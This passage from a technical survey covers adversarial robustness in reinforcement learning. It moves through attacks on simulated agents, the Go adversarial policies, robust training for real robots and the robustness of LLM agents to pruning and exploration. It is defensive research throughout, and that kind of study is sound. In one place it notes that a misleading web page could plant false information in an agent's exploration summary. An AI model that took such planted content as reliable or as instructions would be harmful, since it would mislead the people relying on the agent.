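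Leaving out one kind of attack could have changed the ranking. PA-AD supplied more than half of the attackers but produced the lowest return in only one of the 18 combinations of method and robot. Robust SARSA produced the lowest return in ten. Without Robust SARSA, PA-ATLA's worst return on Walker2d would have been 3737 instead of 1624, well above Advis's worst return.

The size of the budget also affects the comparison. On Hopper, under Robust SARSA attacks, Advis scored 640 points higher than smoothing at a budget of 0.05 but only 37 points higher at 0.1.

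On Walker2d, WocaR had the highest score of any PPO-based method in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests (3791) but the lowest in Andam and colleagues' tests (185). Andam and colleagues used more attackers, which may be one reason for the difference, but their code and training may also have contributed. They rewrote the code for every method and trained small networks without memory for 2 million steps, whereas the best ATLA agents had memory, smoothing and longer training.

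They also found that published code did not always match the published method. For example, the original WocaR code left out the weighting of important states. The original smoothing code had an error in its search for the worst observation. This search starts at the true observation, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to move away. The error made the noise too small early in training, and later projects built on the same code.

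Andam and colleagues chose each method's training settings based on its results against the same attackers that produced the final scores. The scores may therefore be higher than they would be against new attackers.

Testing the six methods at this scale takes about 8,300 CPU-hours per robot. Against PA-ATLA, a random search over up to 56 Robust SARSA settings found attacks nearly as strong as the strongest from the full grid, but none stronger.

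### Attackers that explore

More settings may not help if every attacker explores poorly. An attacker that gets no signal until the agent fails has the same trouble as an agent looking for a distant reward. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, address this with IMAP, which pays the attacker a bonus for exploring:

$$J_{\text{IMAP}} = J_{\text{attack}} + \tau J_{\text{bonus}}$$

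The attacker knows neither the agent's network nor its training reward, only whether the agent succeeds at its task. It can observe the true state and make small changes to what the agent sees. Zheng and colleagues tried four bonuses:

- State coverage rewards the attacker for driving the agent through many different states.
- Policy coverage rewards it for reaching states that earlier versions of the attacker seldom reached.
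- Risk rewards it for luring the agent towards a chosen state, by default the one where the episode started.
- Divergence rewards it for acting differently from its own earlier versions.

A bonus can distract the attacker from doing harm, so an optional rule reduces $\tau$ when the attack stops improving.

The risk bonus helped most when the attacker's reward was sparse. In a version of Walker2d where the agent only has to cross a distant line, the agent's average score was 0.95 without an attack and 0.85 under an older attack that explores with random noise, so a tester with only the older attack would have concluded that the agent was robust. The attack with the risk bonus lowered the score to −0.04, using a tenth of the training data allowed.

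Agents trained for robustness also had weaknesses that exploration could find. The table shows the average return of WocaR agents on the ordinary versions of three tasks.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3616 | 4156 | 6032 |
| Older learned attack | 1850 | 2871 | 4257 |
| IMAP, state coverage | 2140 | 3178 | 3734 |
| IMAP, policy coverage | 1646 | 2874 | 4026 |
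| IMAP, risk | 2917 | 2740 | 4782 |
| IMAP, divergence | 1832 | 2859 | 4759 |

The most damaging bonus was different for each robot. On Walker2d, IMAP made the crouching WocaR agent lean forward until it fell. The best IMAP attack lowered returns by 34 to 54 percent, but the older attack had already achieved most of that reduction, lowering them by 29 to 49 percent.

The best of the four IMAP attacks did more damage than the older attack on 15 of 22 agents, but this comparison favors IMAP because it sets the best of four attacks against a single one. Used alone, the policy coverage bonus, which was the best on average, lowered mean returns by a further 12 percent on Hopper and Walker2d but only 1 or 2 percent on HalfCheetah and Ant.

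The older attack was also at a disadvantage because Zheng and colleagues withheld the training reward it normally uses. On Hopper, the smoothed PPO agent scored 1826 against this restricted version and 1282 against the best IMAP attack. In earlier tests of an agent with the same nominal return, the unrestricted version had reduced the score to 1076.

An attacker's access to the agent's network can matter even more. On Ant, the strongest ATLA agent kept a return of 2611 under the best IMAP attack, but only 220 under PA-AD, which uses the agent's gradients. A good result against a black-box attacker is therefore weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who has a copy of the network.

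### A common benchmark

These comparisons are difficult partly because each research group writes its own tests. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, provide a library with common interfaces for policies, attacks, defences and measures, and with fixed rules for generating random seeds. Its measures include CVaR and a score that combines several budgets:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} G_{\text{attacked}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} G_{\text{clean}}\,d\varepsilon}$$

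Here $G$ is the average return. A score of 1 means that the attack did no harm on average over the budgets.

The benchmark tests DQN, PPO and SAC agents in Lunar Lander and a highway driving task. It combines these six agent-task pairs with four attack settings (three attacks and no attack) and eight defence options, giving $6 \times 4 \times 8 = 192$ combinations. Mohan and colleagues ran each combination at five attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, with three seeds and 40 episodes per seed. The defences alter the observation before it reaches the trained policy. The table shows some of the results. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, and PGD is a version that takes ten smaller steps.

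| Agent and attack | No defence | Moving average | Coarser readings | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, SAC, FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.987 | 0.318 | 0.153 |

Several defences did more harm than the attacks. Averaging the last three observations, which Mohan and colleagues describe as consistently strong, was the most reliable defence on Lunar Lander. But on the highway task, it nearly halved the score of a SAC agent that the attack had not harmed.

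The combined score can stay high even when an agent fails completely at the largest budget. An agent that keeps its full return up to a budget of 0.025, then declines steadily to zero at 0.05, still scores 0.75. Dividing by the clean return is also misleading when that return is poor. The weak PPO agent on Lunar Lander scored up to 1.47 under attack without a defence, and Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. On the highway task, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and defence in the published results, but so would a policy that ignored its observations.

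On Lunar Lander, FGSM harmed the DQN agent more than PGD did, although PGD is usually the stronger attack. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to change the agent's action. Alternatively, PGD may have been poorly tuned. Each of its ten steps is a tenth of the perturbation budget, so it uses the whole budget only if all ten go in the same direction.

The benchmark has no learned attackers or adversarially trained agents so far, so researchers can use it to run tests in a common way but not yet to rank the training methods discussed here.

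### Changes that nobody trained for

A policy may withstand every attack in its threat model and still fail when the picture becomes slightly brighter. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on simple changes to the whole image, none of which require any knowledge of the policy. She measured the damage as

$$I = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{changed score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{lowest possible score}},$$

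so 0 means no loss and 1 means complete failure.

Agents with ordinary training were fragile. In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985. The next table compares the impact of the same changes on an ordinary agent and two with robust training. Each cell lists Zhang and colleagues' smoothed DQN first, then RADIAL, then the ordinary agent.

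| Change | BankHeist | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.96 / 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Perspective | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.00 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.81 / 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

Most of these changes harm performance so much that the methods can't be told apart. The clearest difference favours robust training. In BankHeist, blur hardly affected the smoothed agent's performance but ruined the ordinary agent's.

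Korkmaz bases her case against adversarial training on a further experiment that varied the strength of each change. When she added between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel, adversarially trained agents failed almost completely, while ordinary agents lost very little performance. She reports that ordinary agents were also more robust over a wide range of the other settings. If pixels run from 0 to 255, as her settings suggest, even the smallest of these brightness changes is about three times the budget of 1 that Zhang and colleagues used. Neither group was trained for such changes, so adversarial training seems to have made agents less robust to them.

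In an earlier study, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) calculated the smallest perturbations that could mislead each kind of agent. For adversarially trained agents, these were concentrated at low spatial frequencies, meaning that they varied gradually across the image rather than in fine detail. A uniform change in brightness has the lowest frequency of all, while blur mainly removes fine detail. This could explain both the failure with brightness and the success with blur.

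Adversarially trained agents can also share weaknesses with ordinary ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), Korkmaz calculated a perturbation from an ordinary agent playing CrazyClimber and applied it to adversarially trained agents in other games. Their performance dropped by 54.6 percent in RoadRunner and 65.9 percent in Pong.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe* (Korkmaz, 2024) argues that standard policies generalise better than adversarially trained ones and are more robust to natural changes. The brightness results support this for some Atari agents trained against tiny pixel changes, but they do not show that all adversarial training makes agents less robust. RARL agents, which were trained against adversarial forces, handled changes in mass not seen in training better than ordinary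 agents did.

### New opponents in Go

Adversarial attacks also work in the board game Go, where the adversary is an opposing player who must make legal moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe from capture.

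KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from such positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. They then trained that attacker further against the new program, using 8 percent of the computation spent on the defence, and the attacker's win rate rose to 92 percent. Another attacker won 91 percent of games without using a ring.

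Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, much as ATLA does. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers. However, a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the program's computation, won 81 percent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. More search helped, but the last attacker from the alternating rounds still won 42 percent of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

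Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring that human players could easily handle. The program had learned to resist particular versions of the ring without learning the general pattern. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers after the defence was complete because testing against the old ones would not have revealed this weakness.

### What a sound report should state

A robustness claim means little unless it states the full threat model, including what the attacker knows. Tseng and colleagues, for example, specify that their attacker can query the program's network but cannot read its weights or use its gradients.

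Readers also need to know how hard the researchers searched for an attack, including the kinds of attacker, the range of settings, the amount of training, and whether they tuned the attackers separately for each agent. Tseng and colleagues report the attacker's computation as a share of the defender's, so readers can judge how little computation is needed to defeat the system. Researchers should also hold out some attackers when choosing the agent's settings, so that the final test uses attackers the agent was not selected to resist.

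Running more test episodes with new seeds makes one policy's score more precise, but only more training runs with new seeds show how often the method produces a fragile policy. If one training run in five produces a fragile policy, there is a 51 percent chance that three runs will include none. Many of these papers report only the median agent, which can hide fragile policies even when several runs produce them.

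The choice of average can also hide a single policy's failures. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the episodes. On the ledge, an agent that falls in one crossing out of five has a mean return of −2 but an interquartile mean of 10. A report on safety should therefore include the failure rate or the CVaR over episodes.

Evaluations should report both the nominal return, measured without perturbations but with any defence switched on, and the robust return, in the task's own units. A ratio of the two can make a poor policy look good, and a defence that alters observations can lower the return even when there is no attack.

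Finally, the report should include an ordinary agent for comparison and changes that were not used in training, such as different lighting, mass or friction. Each change should be tested at several strengths, from barely noticeable to severe. If the only setting is severe, every agent may fail, as in most rows of Korkmaz's comparison, and the test then cannot show which training method is better.

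## Results on physical robots and language-model agents

The experiments described so far took place in simulators or games, except for a few runs with RACER's small car. A real robot also faces worn motors, delayed signals and ground that gives way, and no designer can list every such problem in a threat model. Hardware tests therefore show whether an agent has learned to handle disturbances beyond those in its training, although most involve only a few trials.

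### Sparse attacks on a humanoid robot

Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Keep on Going*, trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. One policy walked over rough ground using a laser scan, and another copied recorded human movements such as dances. Their method, SA2RT (selective adversarial attack for robust training), both falsifies the robot's observations and interferes with its actions.

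At each step, the adversary chooses a set of changes and a switch $b_t$, which is 1 if the changes take effect and 0 otherwise. An earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), lists what the adversary can alter: the sensor readings, the scanned height of the ground, the policy's action, the settings of the joint controllers and the motor torques. The adversary receives all the policy's observations, plus information available only in simulation, such as the robot's true speed.

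The designer wants the adversary to attack at only a few steps per episode. SA2RT achieves this by charging a price $\lambda$ for each attack, so the adversary maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat R(s_t,a_t)\right] - \lambda\sum_t b_t.$$

The reward $\hat R$ is high when the robot falls, and it also rises when the body tilts, rotates quickly or moves up and down. The adversary can therefore learn from near-falls before it has caused a fall.

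Suppose a fall is worth 100 to the adversary. On flat ground, an attack raises the chance of a fall by 0.1 percentage points, for an expected gain of 0.1. At the foot of a staircase, it raises the chance by 20 points, for an expected gain of 20. With $\lambda = 1$, the adversary attacks only at the stairs. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it attacks in both places, and with $\lambda = 30$ it never attacks. In the simulations, the trained adversary did not attack the robot on flat ground and toppled it with a few attacks as it reached the stairs. The movement-copying policy performed better as $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then worse as $\lambda$ rose to 10.

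Training starts with a competent robot policy and an untrained adversary, then alternates between training each of them, as in RARL. Starting with a competent policy helps to avoid the shortage of reward that a strong adversary can cause. The game is not zero-sum, because the adversary maximises its own value minus the robot's. The adversary therefore gains less from only slowing the robot down than from also toppling it.

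The main comparison is with domain randomisation, which varies the simulated robot and its surroundings at random. Both methods used the same kinds of perturbation with the same limits, so they differed in how the trainer chose the perturbations. The table shows success rates in simulation.

| Test condition | Clean training | Domain randomisation | SA2RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
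| Learned sparse attacks | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

Random perturbations evidently missed weaknesses that a learned attacker could find. The 95.7 percent figure is less certain because the test description does not mention a new attacker trained against the finished SA2RT policy.

The researchers also trained policies against an adversary that attacked at every step. These policies became too cautious, and without perturbations they lost more performance than policies trained with domain randomisation. SA2RT policies lost less performance as the attacks grew stronger. The paper shows this comparison only in graphs.

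On the real robot, the success rates for crossing five kinds of terrain were as follows.

| Training method | Slopes | Stairs | Gravel | Sand | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 54% | 47% | 71% | 73% | 82% |
| SA2RT | 90% | 84% | 93% | 90% | 95% |

The average success rate rises from 65.4 to 90.4 percent, which the paper describes as a 40 percent improvement. The failure rate falls from about 35 to about 10 percent. The paper reports five groups of ten trials per terrain, but 50 trials can only give even percentages, and five of the ten reported rates are odd numbers, so the description must be incomplete or slightly wrong. The earlier version of the paper reported very similar rates from 20 trials per terrain, which makes the overall result more credible.

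In another test, the robot had to follow a 120-second dance. With the policy trained with domain randomisation, it lost its balance after 65 seconds. With the SA2RT policy, it finished the dance with 32 percent less tracking error.

These gains outside simulation are substantial, and they show that adversarial training helped a real robot. The hardware tests did not include the adversary that attacks at every step, so they do not show that the attacks had to be sparse. SA2RT also continues training a policy that could already walk, so extra training may account for part of the gain.

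SA2RT keeps its adversary's changes smooth over time so that they resemble real disturbances, an idea that came from work on four-legged robots. According to Zhang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues used adversarial attacks in 2024 to test the robots' controllers, then trained the controllers on those attacks to improve them.

### Scheduled forces and a sense of being pushed

*ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy for the same robot without an adversary. The robot first learned to walk without disturbances for 15,000 training iterations. It then trained for another 20,000 with increasing forces, up to 40 newtons, applied to its torso and the ends of its limbs. ADAPT's main addition is an estimate of the disturbance, which the policy receives along with its usual observations.

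The estimate comes from the equation of motion:

$$M(q)\dot v + C(q,v)v + g(q) = \tau_m + \tau_e$$

Here $q$ describes the robot's position and posture, $v$ is its velocity, and $M$, $C$ and $g$ account for inertia, motion and gravity. The motors supply $\tau_m$. Whatever else acts on the robot goes into $\tau_e$, including a push, a load or friction missing from the model. One could solve for $\tau_e$ directly, but measurements of acceleration $\dot v$ are too noisy. ADAPT instead tracks the robot's momentum, in a way that makes its estimate $\hat\tau_e$ approach the true value:

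$$\frac{d\hat\tau_e}{dt} = k\,(\tau_e - \hat\tau_e)$$

With $k = 3$ per second, the estimate reaches 63 percent of a constant push after a third of a second and 95 percent after one second. A filter adds further delay. The estimate responds fast enough to a steady pull or a heavy bag but not to a sudden shove, a limitation that Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. It was less accurate on the real robot than in simulation, probably because of joint friction and errors in the motor model.

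The baseline policy had the same network design and training but did not receive the estimate. In simulation, both policies walked while a constant force of up to 60 newtons pulled on the torso. ADAPT stayed closer to the commanded speed and drifted less, especially under strong forces, and it kept this advantage above the 40 newtons used in training.

The researchers attached weights of 1, 2 or 4 kilograms to the real robot's right hand. The baseline leaned towards the weight and drifted sideways, while the ADAPT policy leaned away from it and walked straighter. Each condition had only three trials, and the paper shows these results mainly as curves.

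Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, applied a similar idea to the Lite3, a four-legged robot that weighs 11.6 kilograms. They trained it only on flat ground, with random changes in properties such as friction, motor strength and mass. The added mass was at most 3 kilograms, and their published list of random changes contains no pushes. PACE gives the policy a disturbance estimate $\hat\tau_d$ and also subtracts it from the torque that the joint controllers request:

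$$\tau = \tau_{\text{controller}} - \hat\tau_d$$

The subtraction corrects for a disturbance even if the policy has never learned how to respond to it. To separate the two uses, Han and colleagues also tested a version that only corrects the torque. The table compares both versions with a baseline that infers its conditions from recent movements and with HIMLOCO, an earlier method that infers them differently. The first column gives the average error in horizontal velocity over eleven simulated changes in load, balance and motor strength. The second gives the recovery time after a simulated push of 80 newtons. The other columns give results from the real robot, on which the researchers did not test HIMLOCO.

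| Method | Velocity error (m/s) | Recovery (ms) | Largest load (kg) | 16 cm drops | Terrain crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.377 | 204 | 7.5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 25 |
| HIMLOCO | 0.198 | 300 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Torque correction only | 0.241 | 144 | 11 | 0 of 5 | 24 of 25 |
| PACE | 0.162 | 72 | 11.5 | 5 of 5 | 23 of 25 |

On the real robot, correcting the torque provided most of the gain in load and all of the gain on rough terrain. Also giving the policy the disturbance estimate helped most when the robot stepped down from a height. However, the baseline was weak, since it failed every time on a lawn. HIMLOCO had a lower velocity error than torque correction alone, so a policy can learn much about a disturbance from the robot's recent movements without an explicit estimate.

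The fast recovery from the push is hard to attribute to an accurate estimate. PACE's estimate follows the same kind of equation as ADAPT's, but with $k = 1$, so by the end of a constant 0.48-second push it would have reached only 38 percent of the true value. Han and colleagues likewise attribute the recovery to the policy and the compensation together, not just to the speed of the estimate.

### Harder experience and better information

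SA2RT changes the agent's experience without giving the finished policy a new sensor, while ADAPT adds information and keeps the training forces the same. Both changes helped, which suggests that neither harder experience nor better information is sufficient alone. Their gains are not comparable because the tasks and baselines differ, and none of these experiments varies both experience and information on the same robot.

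The ledge example shows why an agent may need both. Suppose the agent falls if it ends up more than 0.2 from the centre line, and a steady wind shifts it 0.3 to the left or 0.3 to the right throughout each crossing, with equal probability. An agent that cannot detect the wind can correct for only one direction, so it falls in at least half of its crossings and its average return on the ledge is at most −20. Training in stronger wind can teach it to take the detour, but cannot teach it to cross the ledge reliably.

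If the agent has an estimate that lets it cancel half the shift, it ends up 0.15 from the centre line and crosses safely in either wind. But an agent trained only in still air, where the estimate was always zero, has had no chance to learn what the estimate means, so ADAPT needs a second stage with forces. PACE's torque correction avoids part of this problem because its response comes from an equation. This may explain how the Lite3 carried almost four times the largest load added in training.

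An agent can also use memory to infer a disturbance. If it remembers being blown to the left on its last few steps, it can lean to the right. Memory helped ATLA's agents in a similar way. A disturbance estimate makes this inference easier, but only if the model of the robot is good enough and the disturbance changes slowly.

### Disturbances calculated from a model

A trainer can also use a model of the robot to calculate the adversary's moves. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances*, do this with a technique from control theory that treats the disturbance as an opponent. For each state $x$ of a simplified model, it calculates a value $V(x)$ that is negative where the controller can reach its target whatever the opponent does. The harmful disturbance is then the one that raises this value fastest:

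$$d = \arg\max_d \; \nabla V(x)^{\top} f(x,u,d)$$

Here $u$ is the controller's action and $f$ gives the resulting motion. Such a disturbance does not depend on how well a second network has learned, and its limits can have a physical meaning. But the calculation uses a grid over all states, which is practical for at most about six dimensions.

A quadrotor drone has twelve state variables, so Hu and colleagues used only the six that describe its orientation and rotation. They calculated 21 disturbance policies, with limits from zero to twice the drone's control torque, and gradually made the stronger ones more common in training. Against these disturbances, their method, HJARL, kept a simulated drone flying for 702 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 253 for RARL and 287 for ordinary PPO. Under random disturbances, which HJARL had not trained on, ordinary PPO lasted longer, at 968 steps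 compared with 901 for HJARL.

The hardware test used two TurtleBots, small wheeled robots, in a square arena two metres wide. One robot tried to reach a marked area and the other tried to catch it first. The disturbance was the opponent's movement rather than a push. Against a computer-controlled attacker, HJARL's defender made the catch in six of seven games, RARL's in four, and a defender trained against a population of adversaries in five. Against an attacker steered by a person, HJARL's defender made four catches, RARL's made two, and the population-trained defender made three.

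Seven games are too few to rank the methods. HJARL's and RARL's defenders made ten catches in total against the computer-controlled attacker. If the two defenders were equally good, HJARL's would still get at least six of those ten catches 28 percent of the time by chance. The computer-controlled attacker was also the kind that HJARL had trained against. It simply headed for its goal, because the full calculation for both robots needed about 120 gigabytes.

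According to the model, a perfect defender would always win from the starting positions used. HJARL's defender still lost one game to the computer and three to the person, so the guarantee for the calculated solution did not hold for the learned policy.

### Noise inside a language model

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query or a command, and then reads the reply from its environment. Reinforcement learning can train it on tasks that take many such steps. Before deployment, engineers often reduce the computing resources the model needs by pruning it or by storing its weights at lower precision (quantisation). The deployed policy therefore differs slightly from the trained one.

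Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, found that removing 20 percent of the channels, or internal signals, in the model's feed-forward layers almost eliminated the agent's success in WebShop, a simulated online shop. According to Wang and colleagues, similar changes do much less harm to question answering, where the model gives a single reply. An agent's early mistake can spoil every later step, and its commands must follow a strict format.

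Their method, SPrPO, adds noise to the policy itself during training and leaves the observations and the environment unchanged. It multiplies the activity $h_c$ of each channel by a random factor:

$$\tilde h_c = (1+\xi_c)\,h_c, \qquad \xi_c \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_c^2)$$

The noisy model acts in the environment, and the update compares the old and new policies under the same noise. The update therefore applies to the policy that chose the actions, as it does when ATLA stores the false observations.

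Too much noise in a sensitive channel can ruin an episode and destabilise training. Wang and colleagues therefore derive a condition for how much noise is acceptable:

$$\sum_c \sigma_c^2 S_c \le \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,(L-D)^2$$

$S_c$ measures how strongly noise in channel $c$ affects the estimated improvement. $L$ is the average improvement expected from the update, and $D$ is a deduction for how far the update moves the policy. If $L$ exceeds $D$ and the condition holds, the update does not lower the return for at least a fraction $1-\beta$ of possible noise draws.

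For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and $L - D = 0.3$, the right side is 0.01. If only one channel receives noise, the noise can have a standard deviation of up to 0.1 when the channel's sensitivity is 1, but only 0.01 when it is 100. SPrPO therefore gives sensitive channels less noise and allows more noise overall when the expected improvement is larger. It estimates sensitivity and expected improvement from the episodes it has just collected, so the guarantee holds only approximately in practice.

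Wang and colleagues tested SPrPO in WebShop and in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. They report that SPrPO made training more stable and preserved more of the agent's performance under random noise, pruning and quantisation. The pruning result is the most interesting because removing a channel corresponds to $\xi_c = -1$, which is ten standard deviations from the mean of the training noise (standard deviation 0.1).

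Under the paper's formal definition, a policy is robust if its return under a random perturbation rarely falls more than $\varepsilon$ below its average return under such perturbations. Even an agent that scores 90 without noise and 10 under every perturbation meets this definition. The proof that training converges to a robust policy therefore limits how much the return varies between perturbations, but the drop in return relative to the unperturbed agent has to be measured separately.

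### Exploring before acting

SPrPO's noise does not prepare an agent for unfamiliar environments, such as a kitchen where the cupboards are in different places or a tool with new commands. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Look Before You Leap* that agents often fail in such environments because they rely on what they learned in training instead of looking around. They found that agents trained only to complete tasks tended to stop exploring early or return to the same few familiar places.

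To measure exploration, they define a list of checkpoints for each environment, such as places, objects and possible actions, and calculate the share that the agent discovers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{checkpoints discovered}}{\text{all checkpoints}}$$

Training alternates between ordinary tasks, rewarded for success, and free exploration, rewarded for coverage. The trainer compares several attempts in the same environment and reinforces those with above-average coverage. If four attempts cover 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, the last two become more likely and the first two less likely. If all four have the same coverage, the comparison provides no training signal.

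After training, the agent explores for a fixed number of steps without a task. It then writes a summary of what it found, which goes into its instructions when it receives the task. In one experiment, different models explored for up to 100 steps, but the same model always carried out the tasks, which isolated how useful each explorer's summary was.

Ye and colleagues report that agents trained to explore performed tasks better and were more robust than agents trained on tasks alone, including in a harder variant of ALFWorld. This is evidence that exploration can help an agent when its environment differs from what it expects, but it does not show that the agent can resist an adversary. For example, a misleading web page could add false information to the summary.

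As with ADAPT, part of the benefit comes from better information. The agent learns how to explore during training, then collects facts about the environment it has to act in. The designer must provide the checkpoints for training, and exploration has to be safe. Opening every cupboard in a simulated kitchen only takes time, but trying every button in a real shop could place an order.

### What carries over to text and tools

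The basic model of states, actions and returns applies to text as well as to robots, and so does training on the agent's own perturbed behaviour. Wang and colleagues could also adapt an existing theorem about policy updates, because a network's internal activations are continuous even when its inputs and outputs are words.

The theorem's numbers are less useful for long texts. The deduction in their condition is

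$$D = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest change in the probabilities of the agent's actions and $A_{\max}$ limits how much better or worse than average an action can be. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max} = 1$, no update can improve the return by more than 100. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the deduction is about 4, which leaves room for a useful guarantee. But one action may be a text of 200 words. If an update can change each word with a probability of 0.001, the probability of a different text can reach 18 percent. The deduction is then about 1,300, far more than any possible improvement.

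Perturbation budgets are harder to define for text than for robot sensors. A limit of 0.075 on a joint reading has a clear meaning, and a larger error is usually worse. Adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning, but rewording it completely may leave the meaning unchanged. The number of altered characters or words is therefore a poor measure of how harmful a change is. Certificates based on numerical noise could cover a model's internal signals, but they would not show which web pages or tool replies are safe.

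The methods that depend on physics have no direct equivalent for language-model agents. ADAPT can detect a push because the equation of motion predicts how the robot should move without one. An online shop has no such equation, so an agent has to learn what to expect and may mistake an ordinary redesign for an attack. RARL's idea that a force can stand in for a modelling error has no counterpart either. A range of forces can cover many errors in mass or friction, but practising with one altered tool does not cover every other change to that tool, although it may teach an agent to read error messages carefully.
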